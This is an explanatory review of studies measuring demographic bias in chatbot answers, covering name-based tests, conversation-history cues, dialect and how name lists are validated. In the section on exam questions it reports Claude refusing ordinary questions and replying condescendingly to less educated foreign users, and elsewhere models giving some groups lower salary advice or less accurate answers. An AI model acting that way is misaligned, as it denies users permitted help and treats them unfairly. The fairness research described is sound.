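Hiding the names was essential. In an earlier version, the researchers specified which answer belonged to which group, and GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often gave the same pair that label again, although the same difference can't fit a stereotype in both directions. The researchers also ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because model judges can be biased towards whichever answer comes first.

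Since luck alone should produce as many pairs that reverse a stereotype as pairs that fit it, the researchers subtract one from the other. For a request x:

h(x) = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

The overall rate is the average of h(x) over all requests. If names make no difference, it should be close to zero.

The request for "5 simple projects for ece" shows how this works. ChatGPT suggested early childhood education projects 48% of the time when the user was called Ashley and 5% of the time when he was called Anthony. In the remaining cases it suggested electrical and computer engineering projects. If the tester pairs the answers at random, the four combinations occur this often:

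| | Anthony gets education (5%) | Anthony gets engineering (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ashley gets education (48%)** | 2.4% | 45.6% |
| **Ashley gets engineering (52%)** | 2.6% | 49.4% |

Both users get the same kind of project in 51.8% of pairs. She gets education and he gets engineering in 45.6%, and the reverse happens in 2.6%. If the judge counts every pair that differs, h(x) is 45.6 − 2.6, or 43 percentage points. This is also the gap in how often each user gets education projects, 48 − 5. The subtraction removes the pairs that chance alone would produce and leaves the effect of the name.

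### How often the stereotypes appeared

Across random English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for the models Eloundou and colleagues tested. Some requests can still be strongly affected when the average is this low. If one request in 430 had the same rate as the "ece" example and the rest showed no effect, the overall rate would be 0.1%.

The rate was highest in story writing, the most open-ended task, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models. For the other five, it stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI's public summary gives a maximum of "around 1%" for older models, but that figure is for whole areas of use, so it averages story writing with less affected tasks.

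Gender stereotypes were most common in comparisons of White women's and White men's names, and least common in comparisons of Asian women's and Asian men's names. GPT-4o, the judge, found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes in most areas, with travel a slight exception. The reliability of that result depends on whether GPT-4o detects racial stereotypes as well as gender ones.

The researchers checked this by showing public requests and pairs of answers to paid raters. For gender they used 50 pairs and recruited both women and men. For race, half the raters in each comparison identified with each of the two groups. Eloundou and colleagues then compared the average human rating with GPT-4o's:

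| Groups compared | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction as human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o and the raters agreed strongly on gender, and male and female raters gave similar judgements. For Hispanic and White names, agreement was too weak for us to put much trust in the rates. A low rate of racial stereotypes may mean that ChatGPT seldom produced them, or that GPT-4o and the raters had different ideas of what counts as one.

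The researchers also tried judges from other companies and concluded that none matched people's ratings substantially better than GPT-4o did. That holds for gender, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.85 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.84. But for Hispanic and White names, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.26 on gender, so a tester who switches to a cheaper judge needs to check it against people's ratings again.

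### Finding differences nobody thought to look for

The third measure, unlike the first two, doesn't require researchers to know in advance what to look for. GPT-4o reads batches of requests, each with two answers labelled only "Model A" and "Model B", and suggests how the two sets of answers differ. It then merges overlapping suggestions and checks every pair of answers for each remaining feature. The researchers keep the features whose frequency differs between the sets by more than chance would explain, and consider which of those might be harmful.

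For GPT-4o mini, the strongest differences between women's and men's names were small. The woman's answer used more general, everyday language in 53% of comparisons and gave the simpler explanation in 53%, where 50% would mean no difference between the groups. The man's answer more often had a slightly more professional tone, more technical terms or more detail on each point in a list. These differences emerged only from a sample of 100,000 requests.

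In story writing, the researchers found that main characters more often matched the gender associated with the user's name. Many users would be happy with that, so the researchers report such features separately from harmful stereotypes.

The percentages for style are less certain than those for gender stereotypes. GPT-4o judged features such as simple language consistently, but its judgements matched people's only weakly. It may have detected differences too slight for readers to notice. If so, women do get simpler answers, but the difference may not matter to anyone reading them.

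### Before and after reinforcement learning

Eloundou and colleagues also tested versions of four models from before reinforcement learning. In the tasks they examined, the finished models had biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. This suggests that OpenAI's later training removed much of the stereotyping that the models had learned from text. It also shows that the measure responds when bias is larger, so the low rates in the finished models aren't simply due to an insensitive test. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because companies seldom release a model at that stage of training.

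Outsiders cannot rerun the main analysis because it used private chats, but they can repeat the parts based on LMSYS and WildChat. OpenAI also published the wording that ChatGPT used to pass a user's custom instructions to the model, so that researchers could send the model requests under any name or profile. The company added the test to its standard model evaluations.

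## Does the result depend on how identity is signalled?

OpenAI's researchers changed only the name stored for a user. A chatbot often has more information than a name, because the model also receives everything the user typed earlier in the conversation. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used those earlier messages as the cue in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They added the same question to the end of real people's chats with language models and compared the answers across groups of users.

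### Real conversations as the cue

The chats came from PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. Participants reported their gender, ethnicity, age, religion, education, employment and country. Sometimes they chose their own subject, and sometimes the organisers asked them to discuss their values or something controversial. Conversations average 3.4 turns.

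Kearney and colleagues wrote first-person questions in five areas. Later studies reuse this set under the name Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark.

| Area | What the user asks, for example | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | What starting salary to request, given the job, city, degree and experience | The recommended figure |
| Medical | Whether to see a doctor about a symptom | How strongly the model favours seeking care |
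| Legal | Whether one can refuse to let an employer track one's phone | How strongly the model favours the user's side |
| Benefits | Whether one qualifies for a US government benefit | How strongly the model favours eligibility |
| Politics | Whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent | Whether the model leans liberal or conservative |

The right answer to each question is the same whoever asks, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No", or give a single figure for questions about salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each word, so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer a user would normally see.

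The sensitivity score is the share of questions in an area on which a group's answers differ significantly from those of a reference group, such as men or White users. The bias score measures whether those differences are in the same direction across the area. If women got higher salary figures than men on half the questions and figures lower by the same amount on the other half, sensitivity could be 100% and bias zero.

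In some areas, the two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave significantly different answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half the questions. Several differences were consistent in direction. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits. Older users got lower salary figures and less encouragement to see a doctor. Llama 3 did, however, recommend higher salaries to women than to men.

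A model can have a high sensitivity score even if the differences are small. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant, and at the threshold Kearney and colleagues used, about one question in twenty would pass by chance. For the medical and legal areas, they also selected the questions on which each model was least certain, where even a slight influence is most likely to show. The largest average salary gap was just over $400.

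Nearly all the Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, so comparing them with White participants also compares world regions. Different people wrote the conversations, so the groups' topics differ too. The final question is identical for everyone, but the identity cue is a whole conversation instead of a single name.

### What in the conversation changes the answer?

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment to measure the group differences and find out what caused them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, asking each model 50 questions from each area after the PRISM conversations and after 26,521 English conversations from a second collection, the Community Alignment Dataset. They recorded the models' answers instead of the probabilities.

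Many group differences were again statistically significant, but nearly all were small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and was never more than $571. In the other four areas, the largest difference between groups was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. The choice of which individual conversation came before the questions had a much larger effect, changing the average recommended salary by up to $20,000 and the share of answers of a given kind by up to 50 percentage points.

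This confirms Kearney and colleagues' finding that groups differ on average, but weakens the conclusion that the differences are a serious harm in themselves. Kearney and colleagues warned that biased advice could foster wage gaps, but their largest gap, about $400, is half a percent of an $80,000 salary. The direction of the differences is not very stable either. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older users, while Neplenbroek and colleagues, using other models, found slightly lower ones for younger users.

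To look for causes, Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded each user's demographics and many other features of the conversation, including topic, emotion, politeness, length and readability. They fitted a regression, a statistical model that weights each feature by how well it predicts the answers. Topics generally had the largest weights. For Llama's salary advice after conversations from the second collection, the features together accounted for 78% of the variation. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of tight budgets or job hunting lowered it. Discussing *The Handmaid's Tale* made political answers more liberal. Users who had chatted about pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor, though there is no obvious reason why.

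In the second collection, the organisers assigned many of the opening questions from a fixed list, so the luxury-travel effect is less likely to reflect only the kind of person who chooses to ask about luxury travel.

When people choose their own topics, however, groups choose differently. In PRISM, younger users talked more about job searches, and women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, a topic that made political answers more liberal. A model can therefore treat groups differently even if it responds only to the topic.

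Topic is far from a complete explanation, though. Adding it to the regression reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 14%. A direct comparison of pairs of PRISM users leads to the same doubt. Gemma's average salary recommendations for two people differed by these amounts:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Same topic** | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| **Different topics** | $1,678 | $1,681 |

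Changing the topic adds less than $200 to the difference, and changing the group adds at most $14. Most of the difference remains even when two people share the same topic and group. PRISM sorts its conversations into only 22 broad topics, so some of the remaining difference may come from finer variation in subject matter. Some may also come from features nobody measured.

The models probably weren't inferring users' demographics and adjusting their advice to match. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to predict each PRISM user's demographics from the conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common answer in only two of seven categories, gender and English proficiency. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the user's group from the internal activity of Llama and Gemma. These generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, but their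 accuracy was low.

The study is also limited because its participants were paid to chat and their conversations did not naturally lead to the questions that followed. For example, someone who has just planned a holiday with a chatbot may not go on to ask about burial benefits.

### Four ways to signal the same group

Conversation history is one of several cues to a user's identity, and most studies use a single cue to represent a group. For this to be valid, a test with names and a test with dialect should reach the same conclusion about Black and White users. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, checked this with 14.8 million prompts. They took 501 salary, medical and legal questions from the benchmark by Kearney and colleagues, created more versions by varying details such as the city, and sent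 them to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

They signalled race and gender with first names from three published lists, with real conversation histories from two datasets, and with explicit statements such as "User is a Black male". The names and statements appeared as stored facts about the user, as in OpenAI's study. The fourth cue, dialect, signalled race only. A language model rewrote each request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and the rewritten version was compared with the original in standard English. The rewritten requests were assembled from 546 pieces of text, all of which a native speaker checked, correcting two.

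For each request, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue

They then correlated the shifts that two cues for the same group produced across all the requests. A correlation of 1 would mean the two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern, and 0 would mean the patterns were unrelated.

| Cues compared, same racial group | Average correlation |
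|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversation histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Conversation histories and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The name lists had few names in common, so the 0.99 suggests that the choice of list matters little. Whether a tester uses names or another type of cue matters much more. The correlation was 0.98 when Tonneau and colleagues switched the group from Black to White but kept the type of cue, and 0.66 when they switched the type of cue but kept the group. The models' answers therefore depended more on how a prompt signalled identity than on which identity it signalled. GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across prompts with different types of cue or none, a spread far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

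The choice of cue can change the estimated gap between groups by more than the size of the gap itself. For each cue in nine combinations of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means parity. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one pair of cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, by more than chance would explain. For example, some cues suggested that GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable legal answers, and others suggested the reverse. Comparing women with men also produced reversals in eight of the nine combinations.

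The researchers then measured how often a tester using a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most other cues gave. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They describe these testers as getting the direction of the gap wrong, which is a little too strong. Tests could also find parity, so some of the disagreements were between a gap and no gap. The majority also isn't necessarily right. Names seldom disagreed with it, but each of the three name lists had its own vote, so names made up much of the majority.

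The differences that changed direction were also mostly small. Across all cues, tasks and models, the ratios for race lay between 0.92 and 1.08. A ratio of 0.92 would lower a $90,000 salary recommendation by $7,200, which matters, but names and conversation histories tended to give ratios much closer to 1. The cues are least reliable for showing which group does better when the difference between groups is small.

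### Does the model notice the cue?

One reason for the disagreement is that models often fail to connect a cue with a group. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was "Black", "White" or "Unknown". For prompts with a cue that the user was Black, the table gives the share that each model labelled "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
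| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, by list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Conversation history, by dataset | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Without a cue, Llama and OLMo labelled almost every user White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". A test that uses names might therefore find no racial gap either because the model treats the groups alike or because it infers that nearly every user is White.

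Language models can do much better at connecting names with groups when that is the task. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had models classify people in voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and the best result matched voters' self-reported race 84.7% of the time. Tonneau and colleagues instead put a first name above a question about something else, such as unexplained weight loss. A model that can connect a name with a group when asked may not do so in the middle of another task.

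When a model did guess a user's race, the guess predicted its advice better than the cue did. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher on requests it attributed to Black users than on those it attributed to White users, after the researchers adjusted for the cue and readability. The race that the cue was meant to signal made a difference of only $238.

A cue can also change a model's answer without the model guessing the user's race. OLMo never labelled a user Black because of dialect, yet its answers to requests in AAVE differed by 4% to 8% from its answers to requests in standard English. It was presumably reacting to the wording. The effect still matters for fairness because these users get different answers, but it would be misleading to say that the model had recognised a Black user and treated her differently.

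Tonneau and colleagues measured the readability of prompts with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses the length of sentences and words to estimate the US school grade needed to understand a text. Requests without a cue averaged grade 6. Adding a conversation history raised the grade of the whole prompt by about five, names raised it by about one, and African American Vernacular English (AAVE) lowered it by 0.7. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, and the race the model inferred for the user predicted them in seven.

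Readability is a confounder because it changes along with the identity cue and can affect the answer on its own. It doesn't explain much, though, since readability and race together accounted for about 5% of the variation within requests in Llama's medical and legal advice. The readability formula was also designed for standard English and may misjudge AAVE.

### A second comparison, with more groups and tasks

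In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at about the same time. They collected about 10.5 million answers from seven models, the largest of which were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The cues signalled gender (including non-binary), race and age. The models answered the benchmark by Kearney and colleagues, judged medical claims, wrote about political issues, and decided who was at fault in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

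The six identity cues were a name in either the system prompt or the user's own message, an explicit statement of identity in either of those places, and a conversation history from either a real person or a language model imitating one. Dialect was not among the cues.

Weeber and colleagues found very high correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. This need not contradict the result from Tonneau and colleagues, because the two studies correlated different things. Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues compared the shifts from the answer without a cue. Differences between questions push up the correlation between answers, since a senior engineer will get a higher salary recommendation than a junior clerk whatever cue the prompt contains. For salaries the correlation exceeded 0.98. The answers under two cues can therefore correlate almost perfectly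 even if the cues give different results for a gap of a few hundred dollars.

The gaps between groups depended on how identity was signalled. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for significant differences between groups. They found differences in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 when the cue was a real conversation history, and in 1 when the system prompt contained a name. Only two of the nine cases showed the same differences under any other cue.

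Two studies using the same benchmark found opposite effects of age. When prompts stated the user's age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older people and told them to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often. Kearney and colleagues had earlier left age implicit in the conversation, and found that older users got lower salary figures and less encouragement to see a doctor. The studies tested different models, so the cue may not fully explain the opposite results. Still, a stated age may suggest experience or frailty in a way that an older person's chat about politics does not.

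Weeber and colleagues agree with Tonneau and colleagues that a single cue is a poor basis for a claim about a group and that explicit statements tend to produce larger effects than names. They suggest a model may take a statement such as "I am 60" as a request to tailor the answer. If so, tests with explicit statements overestimate the gaps between users who say nothing about themselves.

Their result for real histories calls for some caution because they used only five conversations for each group and did not match them by content. A single history can change salary advice by thousands of dollars, so a difference between two sets of five may come from the particular conversations rather than the groups. Tonneau and colleagues used fifty histories from each dataset for every combination of race and gender, which is a safer basis but still a small one.

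### What else does a name convey?

Names are a fairly weak cue in both comparisons, but they remain useful because chatbots see them in everyday use. The main difficulty is that names suggest more than race and gender. The résumé experiment measures racial discrimination only if employers reacted to the race a name suggested and to nothing else about the name. Social scientists call this the excludability assumption.

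*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) draws on 151,899 ratings of names by 11,530 Americans. On average, respondents attributed the most education and income to people with White and Asian names, less to people with Black names, and the least to people with Hispanic names. Even when the survey stated a person's degree, respondents placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with White names, although an Ivy League degree narrowed the difference.

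These surveys show that birth records are a weak guide to what a name suggests, though they don't refute Bertrand and Mullainathan's own check against mothers' education. Gaddis (2017) found that people were more likely to see DaShawn and Tanisha as Black than Jalen and Nia. Less educated Black mothers more often chose the first pair of names, and highly educated Black mothers the second. A tester who keeps only the names that signal race most strongly may therefore also be selecting for class.

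Names also suggest age. In *What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre, 2020), 830 Americans guessed the ages of people with 228 first names, and the average guesses ranged from 16 for Cayden to 67 for Deloris. Participants perceived the Black names from the résumé experiment as younger than the White ones. None of the 228 names suggested someone both old and Black, even though Johfre had included names common among Black men born in the early twentieth century. The guesses matched real birth years poorly, so a tester can't correct for age with birth records alone.

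Names can also signal religion. In the Belgian study *Different names, different discrimination?* (2023), 990 people rated names for religiosity as well as origin, gender, class and education. Few tests of chatbots check names this way. One list used by Tonneau and colleagues includes Avrohom, Boruch and Yitzchok among its White men's names, and Mamadou and Ibrahima among its Black men's names. The first three suggest a Jewish family, and the other two a Muslim family from West Africa. If a chatbot responds differently to such names, the difference could reflect religion or immigration as easily as race.

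In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola used an audit with many aliases and detailed public records to test the excludability assumption, which here means that names affect responses only through the race they signal. According to Crabtree and colleagues, the people in that audit did not appear to react to signals of social class. This offers some support for name-based experiments on people, but a language model may have learned other associations.

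Chatbots also process names differently from people. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces for the model, may keep Emily whole but split Emilee into two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined 12 tokenizers. Among common first names with a clear demographic association, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single piece in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. Frequency and length explained only part of this difference.

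Nayeem and Rafiei then paired names that a model processes whole with names it splits into pieces, matching them for race, gender, frequency and length. In prompts about fellowships, jobs, health and loans, the three models they examined gave words such as "excellent" or "promising" systematically different probabilities depending on the kind of name. They don't claim that splitting causes the difference, since the training data may contain more about people with the whole names. Either way, a tester who compares Emily with a rarer Black name may be measuring the model's familiarity with the names.

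### How researchers validate a list of names

Researchers usually select names from records and then test them in a survey. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) started with names that belong overwhelmingly to one group (White, Black, Asian or Hispanic). At least 90% of the people with a given first name had to belong to the group, or 80% for Black names, because fewer names are distinctively Black. The study combined the ten most common first names in each group with the group's ten most common distinctive surnames, which gave 400 full names, and added 200 that pair an English first name with an Asian surname.

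In a survey, 4,026 people rated the names for perceived race, income, education and citizenship. Respondents recognised the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% of the time for names from other groups. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was a US citizen if the person had a Hispanic name rather than a White one. The ratings are public, so researchers can use them to look for Black and White names that suggest similar incomes and education.

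Names matched on those traits can still differ on others. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found wide variation even among names that signal the same race and gender. If a study uses only two or three names per group, an unusual association with one name can look like an effect of race.

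Some groups have no names that clearly signal them. Weeber and colleagues wanted names for non-binary users but found only names that men and women share, so they relabelled that cue "unisex". *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on names and demographics, covers such validity problems alongside ethical ones, including cultural insensitivity.

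A model may not associate a name with the same traits that people do. The Dutch study *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) therefore asked both people and models about the ethnic background, gender, age and class they associated with 80 names. One Dutch model, GEITje-7B-ultra, barely distinguished between the names' ethnic backgrounds, and where it did, its ratings tended to be the opposite of people's, with a correlation of −0.71. The researchers dropped it from their main experiments because a name test on it would have been meaningless.

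The same check can reveal unwanted associations. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked the models what the test names suggested before running the test. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social status they associated with the names also varied by race. Morla and colleagues therefore describe any gap they find as a response to everything a name suggests, not to race alone.

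### Testing with several cues

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users produce, reporting the results for each one separately, and checking what else each cue changes. Weeber and colleagues also advise testing several cues, along with different wordings and tasks.

How realistic a cue is depends on the product. A chatbot with a memory feature will often have the user's name, while a public enquiry service may receive only the question. Conversation history is available whenever the user has already sent a message. Stating race explicitly is realistic where users write profiles of themselves, but few people mention their race before asking about a salary.

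Each kind of cue needs its own check. For names, a tester can choose many per group, match them on perceived class and age, see how the tokenizer splits them, and ask the model what it associates with them. When a request is rewritten in a dialect, a speaker of that dialect can confirm that its meaning hasn't changed. Conversation histories should start from the same topic for every group. Tonneau and colleagues did this with the Community Alignment Dataset, in which people from different groups had sent the model the same opening prompt. The tester can also compare two batches of histories from the same group. If the two batches differ as much as histories from different groups do, there is no evidence of a group effect.

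Adding an explicit label changes little except the stated identity, but few users write one. Real conversations are much closer to everyday use, though they also differ in topic, length and mood. Matching them too strictly could remove differences that real users experience, because people from different groups tend to discuss different things. A tester might therefore report both the gap between typical conversations and the gap that remains when the topics match.

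Reporting the results for each signal separately also keeps the conclusion accurate. Suppose a model recommends salaries 4% lower for requests in AAVE than for the same requests in standard English, but 4% higher for Black names than for White ones. Averaging the two would show no racial gap, although someone who writes in AAVE and has no name on file would still get a lower salary recommendation.

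## Do some users get less accurate or less useful answers?

To show that a group of users gets worse answers, and not just different ones, a tester needs a standard to mark them against. Exam questions come with an answer key, and programming problems come with tests that the code must pass. For health advice, someone with clinical knowledge has to write the standard. Salary recommendations have no answer key to show which figure was right, although a lower one could cost someone money.

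### Accuracy, rubrics and refusals

Testers measure accuracy as the share of correct answers when questions have a known right answer. If many answers could be good, they write a rubric that sets out what to look for and how many points each item earns. A rubric for completeness might list four facts that advice about a medicine must include, so an answer with three of them scores 75%. A rubric for safety lists possible harms and describes mild and serious lapses. The score depends partly on the person or model that applies the rubric.

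A model can also decline to answer. The refusal rate is the share of requests it declines, and it creates two ways to calculate accuracy:

accuracy over all questions = correct answers ÷ all questions

accuracy when answering = correct answers ÷ (all questions − refusals)

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions from group A and gets 90 right. It refuses 20 of the same questions from group B and gets 76 of the other 80 right. Accuracy over all questions is 90% for A and 76% for B. If the tester leaves out refusals, accuracy stays at 90% for A but rises to 95% for B. Group B gets fewer right answers, but the answers it does get are more often right.

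Reporting only one of these figures omits half of that result. Accuracy on answered questions can also overstate a model's ability if the model refuses mainly the hard ones. The fairest comparison measures accuracy only on questions the model answered for both groups, and reports the refusal rates alongside.

### Biographies placed before exam questions

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested three models by putting a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. The models were early-2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are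 well behind the systems people use now.

The first experiment used biographies of four characters: a neuroscientist from Boston, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who apologises for her English, a Texan called Jimmy who repairs old cars, and Alexei, a Russian villager with little schooling and limited English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when the question came with no biography. Overall, accuracy fell most for Alexei, who belongs to both groups. On SciQ, Claude again did worse for the less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops could have been due to chance.

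The four characters differ in more than education and English, though. In the full biographies, which appear in the extended version by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Jimmy writes in dialect ("my talkin' ain't always proper"), Alexei writes in broken English, and their hobbies differ from the scientists'. A model could have reacted to any of these differences, so the researchers wrote two more pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian, in which the wording was very similar and only the education changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

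| Model and question set | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
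| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

The combined effect of education and nationality is clearest in Claude's results. On SciQ, low education lowered Claude's score by 2.4 points for the American user and 25.5 points for the Iranian user. Being Iranian made almost no difference for a highly educated user on this test, so adding the two separate effects would have predicted a score of about 92% for the less educated Iranian user. The actual score was 69.3%.

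GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment. Its earlier drop on TruthfulQA may therefore have come from the dialect, hobbies or caricatured style of the first biographies rather than from education itself. However, it lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ in a later experiment with six other less educated characters.

Llama's results are harder to interpret as bias against the less educated. Its SciQ score fell with all four biographies, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues used biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, Llama scored between 89% and 91%, regardless of the student's country. The researchers report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but Llama's scores with a real and a generated biography of an educated American were more than 20 points apart.

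The PhD biographies also varied by country and gender. GPT-4 and Llama scored almost the same for American, Iranian and Chinese students. Claude was less accurate for Iranians on both question sets but slightly more accurate for Chinese students on TruthfulQA than with no biography. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in the name, and Claude's average score on TruthfulQA was about 2 points lower for the women.

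### What Claude refused to answer

This study counts any reply that doesn't choose one of the options as a refusal. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, 3.0% of those from less educated Americans and 3.6% of those with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused fewer than 2% of questions from every group.

Many of the refused questions were ordinary exam material. Claude refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on nuclear power, anatomy, female health and the 9/11 attacks, among other subjects, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users. When a less educated Russian user asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to his interests in fishing, cars and folk music.

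The SciQ percentages count refusals as failures, so some of the less educated Iranian's lost accuracy must come from questions that Claude never answered. If Claude refused 10.9% of his questions, its accuracy when answering would be about 78%, still far below the 99% it reached without a biography. But the 10.9% is an average over both question sets and several users. If the rate for this user on SciQ was nearer 30%, refusals could explain the whole drop. The published figures don't show whether Claude only withheld answers it could have given or also gave more wrong ones, and the two problems would need different fixes.

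Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals for condescending, patronising or mocking language. They found it in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of those to highly educated users. If that share applies to the 10.9% of questions that Claude refused from less educated foreign users, about one in 21 of these users' questions received a condescending refusal. It's a little unclear which replies the percentage is based on, because some of the published examples aren't refusals. In one, Claude correctly answers "bar graph", but in mock-Russian English.

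Several replies read as if Claude was playing the man in the biography instead of talking to him. Asked how to beat inflation, it began with a stage direction about speaking broken English, then explained that people in his village didn't worry about complicated money matters. People rarely send a biography followed directly by a question, and Claude may have taken it as a character to play. If so, the result is partly a product of the test's format, though the answer would be no more useful to a real Alexei. Other replies clearly address him, so role-play can't be the whole explanation.

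The researchers suggest three causes but tested none of them. The models may have picked up biases from their training data, which would fit the common human prejudice against non-native speakers. Non-expert raters may have rewarded answers that confirmed their own mistaken beliefs, which would teach a model to tell less educated people what they expect to hear. Training may also have taught Claude to withhold some answers to avoid misleading the user.

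Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence on English proficiency is from *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), which examines how people write rather than what they state about themselves. It found that 34 open-weight models gave lower-quality answers to less fluent prompts. Other researchers have since used stated profiles with newer models and different tasks.

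### Profiles stored in memory

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, put the user's profile in the system prompt, as a chatbot with memory might. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 people, such as a full professor at Stanford and an adjunct at a regional university. They gave fifteen models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct choice is joy.

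The right answer is about Kevin, so it shouldn't depend on who is asking. To make sure, nine people reviewed the questions, and the researchers dropped any whose answer might reasonably vary with a person's background, leaving 33 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
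| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

These results combine the effect of adding a profile with the effect of what the profile says. Adding any profile lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by more than 10 points, even when the user was wealthy and well connected. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users was much smaller, at 2.7 points. Of the 15 models, six scored significantly lower for disadvantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 points, and one (Qwen2.5 7B) scored significantly higher. On a test of 33 questions, each question is worth 3 points, so most of these gaps amount to about one question.

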